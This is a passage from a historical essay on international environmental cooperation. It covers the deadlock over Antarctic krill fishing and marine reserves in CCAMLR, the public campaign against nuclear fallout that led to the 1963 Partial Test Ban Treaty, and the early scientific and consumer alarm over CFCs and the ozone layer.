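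China changed its position on the Ross Sea a year later. The Star's *Antarctic sanctuary moves closer with China support* (2015) reported that officials understood Russia to be the last holdout. Russia agreed in October 2016, after John Kerry, then the US Secretary of State, had pressed Moscow. It also helped that the reserve lasts for only 35 years, and that toothfish boats in the region kept their overall catch limit and moved to other parts of it. Hardly anyone was fishing for krill in the reserve area.

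After the vote, campaigners quoted in Scoop's *Major Victory for Protection of the Southern Ocean* were confident that the Weddell Sea and East Antarctica would follow in the coming years, but neither has. According to Polar Journal, the sponsors of the proposed East Antarctic reserve cut it from seven areas to three and gave up Prydz Bay to address China's concerns about future krill fishing, but China still did not support it.

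### From 2024 to the record catches

Argentina and Chile proposed a reserve around the western Antarctic Peninsula in 2017. The proposal covers some of the world's best krill grounds and so affects a growing industry. Norway's only krill company, Aker QRILL, took 52% of the catch in the 2025 season and planned to launch a fourth ship in 2026. China, helped by state subsidies, went from four ships to five in 2025 and licensed a sixth in 2026.

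In 2024 members tried to negotiate a deal that would give the fleets higher catch limits and the conservationists a reserve. The talks failed. Dialogue Earth's *Fishing rows leave Antarctic protections dead in the water* quotes an observer who thought China's priority at the talks was to expand the fishery. Because members could not agree on anything, they also lost an older rule that had divided the 620,000 tonnes among four areas and allowed no more than 155,000 tonnes near the Peninsula.

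The effect was immediate. In the 2024/25 season the fleets passed the trigger level for the first time, by 4,917 tonnes, according to CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025). About 58% of the catch, or roughly 360,000 tonnes, came from the Peninsula area, more than twice what the old rule had allowed. The fishery closed early, on 1 August 2025. *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026) reports that it closed early again on 12 August 2026, more than three months before the season was due to end.

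### What each side says

China argues that the present limits are out of date and that nobody has shown any damage. It told the 2025 meeting that boats naturally gather where the krill are, and that the concentrated catch of the previous season had caused no ecological harm. It refused to bring back the lapsed rule, which it considered out of line with the best available science, and called the earlier renewals a "pointless delay". China also complains that members ask for less evidence to close an area as a reserve than to fish in it. It wants each reserve to have baseline data, a complete research plan and an end date. Matts Johansen, the head of the Norwegian company Aker BioMarine, gave De Augustinis a simpler account of the same meeting, in which some countries refused the new quotas and China then refused the reserve. Johansen has a commercial interest in those quotas, but his account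 fits China's public complaint that others insisted on tying the quotas and the reserve together.

Russia objects to the reserves on different grounds. It says that their sponsors have not identified any threat from fishing to justify them, and that members review fishing rules every year but a reserve proposal only once. It also argues that nobody can judge whether the Ross Sea reserve is working, because CCAMLR has never approved a research plan for it. This argument has some merit, but the Scientific Committee did endorse a plan, which the commission could not adopt without consensus. Russia did accept some restraint on krill fishing near the Peninsula, insisting in 2025 that any new limit for that area stay within the overall trigger level.

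Norway wants both a larger fishery and more protection. Its 2025 proposal would have replaced the fixed catch limit with one that scientists adjust as they learn more. It would also have nearly doubled the permitted catch, to about 1.1 million tonnes. The proposal included areas closed to fishing and was meant to fit with the Argentine and Chilean reserve. Norway is also a sponsor of a reserve in the Weddell Sea.

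Argentina, Chile, Australia and the European Union are open to a larger catch in principle, but they want it to come with the reserve, better monitoring and fishing that is more spread out. Chile said it would accept no increase without the reserve, and pointed out that it still fishes after protecting 43% of its own waters. These countries have used the consensus rule too, by refusing to raise the trigger level. Australia told the meeting that this refusal showed CCAMLR was working, although it also said that consensus is "not a right of veto".

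The scientific dispute is partly about scale. According to industry figures reported by The Fish Site, the trigger level is about 11% of the full catch limit and less than 1% of the 63 million tonnes of krill that a survey estimated in 2019. Matthew Savoca, a whale researcher at Stanford University, responds that the survey covered an area about the size of Europe, while the fishing takes place on "two pinheads". Penguins feeding their chicks cannot cross the Atlantic sector to find the krill that trawlers have left. The Scientific Committee advised that the concentrated catch was "not precautionary", and most members accepted this. China is right that no one has demonstrated harm, but members on all sides say that monitoring needs to improve, so the lack of proof is weak evidence of safety.

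By the end of the 2025 meeting, most members were willing to leave the reserve aside and just restore the old division of the catch, but even that failed.

### Hobart, October 2026

Pressure grew before the next meeting. In March 2026 a ship belonging to the campaign group Captain Paul Watson Foundation deliberately rammed a Norwegian krill vessel. In April the International Union for Conservation of Nature listed emperor penguins and Antarctic fur seals as endangered, and the European Parliament asked for a five-year moratorium on krill fishing. Some shops had already taken krill products off their shelves, according to For the Ocean's *Antarctic ecosystems on the line* (2025).

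The talks ended on 30 October without a new reserve or new krill rules. CCAMLR has created only two reserves in the seventeen years since it promised a system of them (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). But China did propose a reserve of its own, in the Cosmonauts Sea off East Antarctica. Walters (2026), in *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, reports that it follows a model of protection that China is trying to write into CCAMLR's general rules. The proposal may therefore be as much an attempt to set terms for the other reserves as a change of heart. Key members also agreed to meet before the 2027 session to work on the Peninsula reserve and the krill limits together, according to Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026), which carries a statement from the campaign Antarctica2030. Campaigners have an interest in sounding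 hopeful, but a planned meeting is more than they had a year earlier.

### Why mining was easier to stop

The campaigners were not obviously weaker in the krill dispute than in the mining dispute. ASOC took part in both, and it now attends CCAMLR meetings as an official observer, whereas in the 1980s it had to rely on leaks. The scientific advice on krill is also more specific than any available on mining in 1989, when there was no mining to study.

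The largest difference is that companies now earn money from krill. They have ships to pay for and customers to supply, and their governments represent those interests at the meeting. The krill companies' association, which is an observer like ASOC, has accepted some limits. Its members have stayed out of certain penguin feeding grounds since 2019, and Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) puts the protected area at more than 74,000 square kilometres. But some governments complained in 2025 that the association had not kept its promise to also spread its catch as the lapsed rule required.

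Under the consensus rule, a veto protects whatever happens when there is no agreement. Australia and France stopped the minerals convention by refusing to ratify it, so nobody got permission to mine, but China and Russia can stop a reserve in the same way, and fishing then continues. This is why the trigger level has survived pressure from Norway and China, while the rule dividing up the catch, which had an expiry date, lapsed as soon as members disagreed. The mining ban has no expiry date and was designed to be very hard to undo.

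This also explains why a seemingly obvious bargain has been so hard to strike. Most members say they could accept a larger catch together with a reserve. But the reserve's supporters would lose their only leverage if the catch limit rose first, and China and Norway would lose theirs if the reserve were created first. Each side would have to trust the other to finish the deal, or both parts would have to take effect at once.

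### Finding out what governments are deciding

An advocate has to know what is being proposed and who is blocking it. Both have long been hard to find out for the annual meetings of the Antarctic Treaty states, which are separate from CCAMLR's. This improved a little in 2026, when the treaty's secretariat published the minutes less than a month after the meeting in Hiroshima, possibly faster than ever before. Walters (2026), in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, credits a push by Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea. The negotiations remain closed, so outsiders learn of a decision too late to influence it, though early enough to prepare for the next meeting.

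CCAMLR's published 2025 report is detailed, but it often attributes objections to "some Members" or "one Member" without naming them. That year the European Union offered to pay for an independent review of CCAMLR's performance. When some members objected to including campaign groups on the review panel, the EU removed those groups and the fishing experts. One member, which the report does not name, still blocked the review.

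Scientists can face worse than exclusion. At the same meeting, Ukraine announced that Russia had imprisoned Leonid Pshenichnov, a biologist who had advised the Ukrainian delegation for more than twenty years, on charges connected with that work. Russia replied that he was a Russian citizen and that his case was not CCAMLR's business.

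## Nuclear fallout and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, after nine years of public alarm about fallout. Millions of people protested about the fallout that came down on them, whereas Antarctica had no inhabitants to protest about what governments did there.

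### Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a United Nations territory it administered. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the planners expected a yield of 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT) and got 15, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The bomb stood on a coral reef, and the blast turned the coral into huge amounts of radioactive debris. About five hours later a white powder began to fall on Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. The Brookings Institution recounts that many people thought it was snow, and played in it and ate it. The Americans did not evacuate the islanders for two days.

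The United States had meant to keep the test secret, but the powder also fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, 14 miles outside the US Navy's declared danger zone. The boat reached port on 14 March with 23 contaminated men on board. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September of a liver disease that the radiation may have made worse. The US government sent his widow about $2,800, and the following January it paid Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and other tests.

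The Marshall Islanders fared worse. In April 1954 their representatives petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or, failing that, to make the United States take precautions and pay compensation. American officials replied that the tests served peace and security, and that the islanders had no medical reason to expect permanent effects on their health. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout might account for as much as 55% of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae, according to the National Security Archive. The people exposed to Bravo's fallout received no compensation until the mid-1960s. They had no vote in the United States and no government of their own, and in the earlier model their harm had a weight close to zero.

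Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within weeks because they thought the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would use a pause to catch up.

### From grass to bone

Much of the worry about fallout concerned strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions. Wind carries it around the world and rain washes it onto pasture. Cows eat the grass and pass the strontium into their milk, which children drink. Scientists in St. Louis called this route the "milk pathway", according to Medical Xpress (2009). Strontium resembles calcium chemically, so the body builds it into bones and teeth. It takes 28 years to lose half its radioactivity, and meanwhile it irradiates the surrounding bone and marrow.

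The body prefers calcium to strontium, but less strongly in infancy. In *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, Rosenthal compared the ratio of strontium-90 to calcium in the diet with the ratio in new bone and teeth. The ratio in a fetus was about 18% of the ratio in its mother's diet. The figure was about 35% for older children and about 80% for bottle-fed infants. Infants therefore had the least protection, and they lived almost entirely on milk.

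Nobody could say with confidence how much harm the fallout did. Most people received small doses, and what doctors knew about radiation came mainly from large ones. A small dose might do proportionately little harm, or it might do none below some threshold. A government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States, or about one for every 16,000 people living there at the time. More than a quarter of a million Americans were dying of cancer every year around 1960, so no doctor could have picked out the extra cases. Officials could truthfully tell parents that the risk to their child was tiny, even though thousands of people across the country might die.

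### The Baby Tooth Survey

In 1958 a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, began collecting baby teeth to measure how much strontium-90 children were absorbing. *Baby Tooth Survey*, the survey's booklet for parents, explained that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made and tested American nuclear weapons, had already observed the amount in soil and food rising every year. Teeth were convenient to study because the crown of a baby tooth forms before birth and in the first months afterwards and then hardly changes, so it keeps a record of the child's diet at that age.

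Dentists, librarians and schools spread the word, and volunteers catalogued the teeth. The researchers grouped the teeth by type and the child's year of birth, then measured the strontium-90 per gram of calcium in pooled samples. The Missouri Encyclopedia describes a laboratory at Washington University, paid for by the US Public Health Service, whose radiation counter had a shield made from the hull of an old battleship. The laboratory was not running until 1961.

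Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. Her paper, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, drew on 20,439 teeth from 1959 and 1960. It showed that teeth give accurate information about strontium-90 in bone, and that collecting them on a large scale was practical.

Rosenthal, whose laboratory did the measurements, later found an average of 0.45 picocuries (a unit of radioactivity) per gram of calcium in the teeth of children born in 1952–54. In front teeth, the figure was 2.19 for children born in 1956, 3.46 for 1958, and 10.6 for late 1963 and early 1964. Compared with teeth from St. Louis, those from California had about half as much radioactivity, and those from east Texas and New Orleans had about a quarter more. By 1970 the survey had collected about 300,000 teeth.

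Given the dates, the survey is unlikely to have persuaded President John F. Kennedy to sign the treaty, though popular accounts give it a great deal of credit and The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) states that it "ultimately persuaded" him. The survey's best-known result, reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* and elsewhere, is that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. But children start losing their front teeth at about six, so nobody could have collected teeth from those born in 1963 until the end of the decade. The only results available before the treaty came mostly from children born in the early 1950s, before the heaviest testing. President Dwight Eisenhower had also proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, two and a half years before the survey's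 first paper.

The survey may have had more influence on ratification. Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University, presented its findings to the Senate in 1963 in support of the treaty. The survey also made fallout personal for the tens of thousands of families who had sent in a tooth, and this may have affected opinion more than the measurements did. But it could not settle the argument about health. The UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* notes that the researchers measured exposure and did not follow up the children.

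### Petitions, marches and denials

Scientists outside government were challenging official statements long before the tooth survey. Officials had told the public that hydrogen bombs were "clean", but the physicist Joseph Rotblat calculated from *Lucky Dragon* samples that one produced about a thousand times more fallout than an ordinary atomic bomb, according to Physics Today's *The first nuclear test ban treaty* (2009). In 1957 the Nobel-winning chemist Linus Pauling predicted that the tests already held would cause a million early deaths and leave 200,000 children with serious mental or physical defects. Such numbers depended on the assumption that even the smallest doses do harm. Pauling also drafted a petition for an international agreement to stop testing, and in January 1958 he presented it to the United Nations with signatures from more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries.

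In Japan, where the *Lucky Dragon* had revived memories of Hiroshima, about 30 million people had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs by the summer of 1955. British campaigners founded the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in 1958 and marched between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. The main American groups were the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and later Women Strike for Peace. Soviet citizens were not free to organise, though Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, objected to the tests in private.

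The AEC denied that the tests were harming anyone's health and attacked its critics. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, claimed that the *Lucky Dragon* had been inside the danger zone. In private the agency was less sure. Its own studies raised questions about strontium-90 in the food supply, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr and Montford, 2003). In May 1954 its medical division warned that some of the fishermen might not recover, and officials asked a congressional committee to keep the report quiet. When a West Coast cannery found three radioactive tuna from Japan that summer, the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo. The critics were often warning the public about dangers that officials already suspected.

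Protest did reach the people in charge. Eisenhower complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In April 1958 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that the United States could lose allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain if it did nothing about arms control. Wittner quotes similar remarks in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* and concludes that governments gradually adapted their policies to the public. But both men were worried about their country's reputation rather than the harm fallout did to people's bones. In the earlier model, this kind of pressure lowers c, the net cost of restraint, by making testing politically damaging, so it can work on leaders who do not care about the harm itself.

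### The experts in Geneva

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests, which put Washington under pressure to do the same. That month a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised Eisenhower that a ban could be verified and would leave the United States ahead in nearly every class of weapon. Eisenhower, the British prime minister Harold Macmillan and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to let scientists first study how to detect tests.

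Experts from both blocs met in Geneva that summer. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT), and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when inspectors should visit a suspicious site. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year if the others did too. Negotiations began on 31 October, after all three countries had hurried through a last series of tests. France was not part of the arrangement and exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

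The agreement among the scientists soon weakened. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and data from American tests in 1958 seemed to show that the two were harder to tell apart than the experts had thought. US Air Force analysts had in fact greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet delegates rightly challenged the figures, but the Air Force work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the mistake.

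Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, had raised another difficulty. He theorised that an explosion in a large enough cavity would pass much less of its energy into the surrounding rock, so distant instruments would record only a faint tremor. On paper this effect, called decoupling, could make a 100-kiloton test look like one of half a kiloton. Even a 10-kiloton test would have needed a cavity of about a million cubic metres, and some of Eisenhower's advisers doubted that anyone could dig one. But in July 1959 his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that the United States would have to inspect about 1,715 tremors a year to have much chance of catching a series of small tests. Eisenhower concluded that policing underground testing seemed impossible.

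Scientists gave the negotiators a common technical language but disagreed about whether tests could be hidden. Edward Teller, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that they could, while Carson Mark of the Los Alamos laboratory disagreed. Harold Brown, a scientist on the American delegation, reported that his Soviet counterparts accepted the decoupling theory in private but denied it in public.

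### The number of inspections

The dispute narrowed to how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The figures below come from Burr and Montford.

| Period | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None, by late in the year |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10, though Kennedy would consider 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |

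The two sides were only two or three inspections a year apart, but James Goodby, who worked on the American proposals, says in the ADST archive of diplomats' recollections that the Senate was unlikely to ratify a treaty with only three. The Soviets also refused to discuss what an inspector would be allowed to do.

Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would be spies. He had some reason to, because Eisenhower had spoken in 1959 of the value of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was, so for him, accepting inspections meant giving away a military secret.

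### The return to testing and an explosion in space

Khrushchev ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest in history. Kennedy resumed underground tests within weeks but put off atmospheric tests until spring 1962. The two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962. The campaigns were already large and active, so public pressure alone could not stop a government that thought it had military reasons to test.

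One American test harmed equipment rather than people. On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb, Starfish Prime, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion put out street lights in Hawaii and released electrons that the earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt around the planet. Satellites passing through the belt began to fail. At least six were damaged, including Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, and Telstar, an American communications satellite launched the day after the test.

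Governments that tested nuclear weapons in space were damaging their own property and their allies', so they had a reason to stop even if they gave no weight to the commons. But negotiators had discussed banning these tests as early as 1960, so the Starfish test could only have strengthened a case they already accepted.

### From the missile crisis to Moscow

On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice of two treaties, and the Soviets turned down both. One would have banned all tests and required inspections. The other, which Goodby drafted with his colleague Thomas Pickering, would have exempted underground tests and needed no inspectors.

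Two months later the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. In his letter of 27 October offering terms for a settlement, Khrushchev mentioned that a settlement could make a test ban easier (*Scientific Federal Agencies & the United States Negotiation*, 2017). Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC under Kennedy, recalled that after the crisis Kennedy was more devoted to arms control than any other president he had known (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)*, 2016).

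In November 1962 Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE, asked Kennedy whether he should visit Khrushchev to help the talks along. Kennedy agreed, and Cousins travelled between the two men over the next few months. In Wittner's account, Cousins overcame Khrushchev's suspicions, then persuaded Kennedy to make a major speech on relations with the Soviet Union and wrote part of it. Goodby thinks Macmillan did more than anyone to keep the effort going, and used to pass his own ideas to the British embassy so that they would reach Kennedy under Macmillan's name. *Physics Today* credits the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both blocs met privately. All of them probably helped, but Cousins is the clearest case of a campaigner whom both leaders were willing to hear, and he approached them after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both.

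In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy called for easing the Cold War, announced new talks in Moscow and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt". In July, Khrushchev announced in East Berlin that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The Moscow talks opened on 15 July and took three weeks. The US Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

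### Underground testing as the substitute

Three things made the limited ban acceptable. Neither side needed inspectors on the other's territory, because debris from an explosion in the air drifts across borders, where other countries can collect it. The treaty removed the fallout that the public had complained about. It also let the weapons laboratories keep working. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs had insisted that the United States needed to test "in all environments", but they accepted the treaty on condition that underground testing continued and that the country improved its own means of detecting violations.

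This fits the earlier model, in which the expense of inspection could keep governments from signing an otherwise worthwhile treaty, while a cheap substitute for inspection made a treaty worth signing even for governments that counted little of the harm.

Supporters of testing were the first to consider a partial ban that would allow underground tests. Teller was already looking for one in September 1958. In January 1959 John McCone, who had replaced Strauss at the AEC, proposed banning tests in the atmosphere and continuing them underground until the question of verification was settled. Dulles told him this was politically impossible, because the world expected a full ban and would blame the United States if the talks failed. The 1963 treaty was close to McCone's plan. Campaigners had helped make some agreement necessary, but much of the treaty's design came from officials who wanted to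 protect the weapons programme.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground after the treaty. The United States held 1,030 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* (Knox, 2025). About 700 of them took place after the treaty. The Soviet Union held about 220 tests before it and almost 500 afterwards. Underground tests sometimes leaked, but most people no longer had fallout to worry about, and Wittner notes that pressure to end testing declined. The State Department judged that the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons.

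The treaty had a large effect on the air. The strontium-90 in St. Louis milk fell from an average of 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in the first half of 1964 to about 9 by 1967. The level then stopped falling, which Rosenthal took as a sign that fresh strontium-90 was still entering the environment. France and China had refused to sign the treaty, which they considered hypocritical, and were still testing in the atmosphere. Burr and Montford count 50 French atmospheric tests over the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, and 23 Chinese ones between October 1964 and 1980. France moved its tests underground after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice in 1973.

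### Public pressure and strategy

Kennedy had strategic reasons for wanting a test ban. In March 1963 he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and his greatest worry was China. He told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviets would consider joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev did not respond, but Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China, with which he had quarrelled. The Soviets were also anxious to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany. State Department analysts had suggested as early as 1958 that Moscow saw a ban as a "relatively cheap way" to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

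These motives explain the years of effort to get a comprehensive ban better than they explain the treaty that resulted. A country could still develop a bomb by testing underground, though at greater expense. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that a ban limited to the atmosphere would hold anyone back, but thought it was "worth a try". China exploded its first bomb fourteen months after the signing.

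Fallout was certain to end once the three powers stopped testing in the air. Fear of it had already led to the ban on nuclear explosions in Antarctica. It also seems to have influenced Kennedy, who tested underground almost at once when he had military reasons to test, but delayed atmospheric tests until 1962. His advisers repeatedly warned him about world opinion. Without public alarm, the superpowers might still have moved most of their testing underground eventually, but it is hard to see why they would have promised to do so in 1963. The public pressed for much more than an end to atmospheric testing, but lost most of its influence once the air was clean.

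### Where nuclear testing stands now

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. It has 188 signatories but is not in force because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Most nuclear powers have nevertheless stopped testing. The United States has not conducted an explosive test since 1992, and only North Korea has openly conducted one this century.

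In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He repeated the call to reporters, and three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests under discussion did not involve nuclear explosions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*. FCNL (2025), a Quaker lobby group, reported that in November the United States was the only country to vote against a United Nations resolution supporting the 1996 treaty. Resuming underground tests in Nevada would take at least 36 months, according to an estimate in the Kyiv Post's *Trump Orders Pentagon to ‘Immediately’ Begin Nuclear Weapons Testing*. Experts in Losey's *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (2025) warned that other countries would follow and use the chance to catch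 up. Bethe's panel had made much the same argument for a ban in 1958.

The dispute over detecting tests has also returned. In 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. China denies testing. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the seismic data inconclusive and notes that on-site inspections, which might settle the matter, cannot begin until the 1996 treaty is in force. The treaty's monitoring network is already running and can detect much smaller explosions than the instruments of 1963 could. However, The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that the network is short of money.

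On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated a decoupled explosion. A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to the two countries' nuclear sites.

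## How scientists and consumers raised the alarm over the ozone layer, 1974–1986

The alarm over the ozone layer began with a prediction, whereas scientists had already found nuclear fallout in milk and bones by the time large numbers of people protested against it. In 1974 two chemists in California calculated that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would eventually thin the ozone layer. Within a year or so many Americans were giving up the sprays, although nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

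### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. It makes up about 3 parts in 10 million of the atmosphere (Rowland, 1995, *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*). Around 90% of it lies between 10 and 50 kilometres up, mostly in the stratosphere. It forms when short-wave ultraviolet light from the sun splits an ordinary oxygen molecule into two atoms, each of which can join another oxygen molecule. Ozone and ordinary oxygen together stop all ultraviolet light with a wavelength below 290 nanometres. Ozone also absorbs some of the ultraviolet light just above that wavelength, which can damage DNA and cause skin cancer.

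CFCs came out of the laboratories of General Motors in the 1920s, as refrigerants that would neither poison anyone nor catch fire. Their stability made them useful, and it also keeps them in the air. The lower atmosphere gets rid of most gases in one of three ways: sunlight breaks up coloured ones, rain washes out soluble ones, and chemical reactions destroy nearly all those with bonds between carbon and hydrogen. None of this works on CFCs. They drift about for decades until they rise to 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the oxygen and ozone that had shielded them. There, harsher ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in a cycle of two reactions:

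- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone, and they produce ordinary oxygen and free the chlorine atom to start again. Rowland estimated that one chlorine atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules, and industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

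### From a ship's air samples to a press conference

The scientists who worked this out were not at first investigating CFCs as a danger. The British scientist James Lovelock had invented a detector that could find minute traces of them. In 1971 he took it on a voyage from England to Antarctica and found one of the main CFCs in every air sample. The atmosphere held roughly as much of it as manufacturers had ever produced, so apparently almost nothing was removing it.

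F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about these measurements at a workshop in Florida in January 1972, according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Prof. Dr. F. Sherwood Rowland > Research Profile*. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had played down the dangers of fallout, funded his research on radioactive atoms. In 1973 he asked the commission to let him study what became of the CFCs. It agreed, provided that he took the money from his work on radioactivity. Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, chose the problem from several that Rowland offered him. Neither had much experience in atmospheric chemistry.

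Earlier that year Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan had discovered the chlorine cycle. They were interested in volcanoes and in the exhaust of the planned space shuttle, and they knew of no large source of chlorine in the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland found the cycle independently before the Michigan work was published, and they identified CFCs as the missing source.

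Rowland and Molina published their theory in *Nature* in June 1974. Rowland (1987) recalled that it "passed almost unnoticed". In September they took five copies of a 150-page report to a meeting of the American Chemical Society. The society organised a press conference, where the two called for a ban on releasing CFCs into the air. The story ran across the country, and within weeks they had to hand out about 250 more copies. In late October the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, convened a five-member panel, including Rowland, to judge how urgent the problem was.

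He was thus campaigning for a ban while helping to assess the case for one, which gave critics an obvious objection. But the *Nature* paper alone had moved nobody to act. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator of the 1987 treaty, argues in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that scientists had to leave their laboratories and share responsibility for policy before anyone would take the theory seriously.

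In 1975 two research groups sent up balloons to collect air from the stratosphere. The quantities of CFCs at each height closely matched the predictions, which showed that the gases were reaching the stratosphere and breaking up there. Scientists did not yet know whether ozone was disappearing as a result.

### The first wave of alarm

*The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* dates political concern about the ozone layer to the debate over supersonic airliners in the early 1970s. Americans had therefore already heard that human activity might damage the ozone layer when aerosol cans came under suspicion. The cans accounted for about half of the CFCs used worldwide in 1974. In an episode of the television comedy *All in the Family*, a husband picks up his wife's hair spray and tells her that it is a killer.

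In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, petitioned the federal product safety commission to ban CFC sprays immediately. ELR's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) reports that NRDC cited growing scientific evidence, and describes a Harvard forecast that the ozone layer would shrink by 10% within 15 years. The commission rejected the petition in July 1975 for lack of evidence.

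Congress took an interest sooner, and three of its committees held hearings between December 1974 and September 1975, according to Pielke and Betsill's *Policy for science for policy* (1997). In June 1975 a federal task force called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern" and recommended that agencies start writing rules if the National Academy agreed. Legislators in a dozen states introduced bills. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975) show members asking whether sprays needed these gases at all and hearing that manufacturers could simply use another gas. That June, Oregon became the first state to ban CFCs in aerosols, according to NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*.

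Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of aerosols, acted in the same month. On 17 June its chief executive, Sam Johnson, announced that the company had removed CFCs from its production lines. It bought a full-page newspaper advertisement and planned a new label telling customers to "Use with confidence". SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, the company's own flattering account, says that a rival executive shouted at Johnson that he would ruin the industry, and that the company gave up a leading antiperspirant business in Britain. But it also says that the replacements, propane and isobutane, were among the cheapest gases available and saved the company millions of dollars. In the earlier model, c was below zero for many of its products, and the company could also advertise its restraint.

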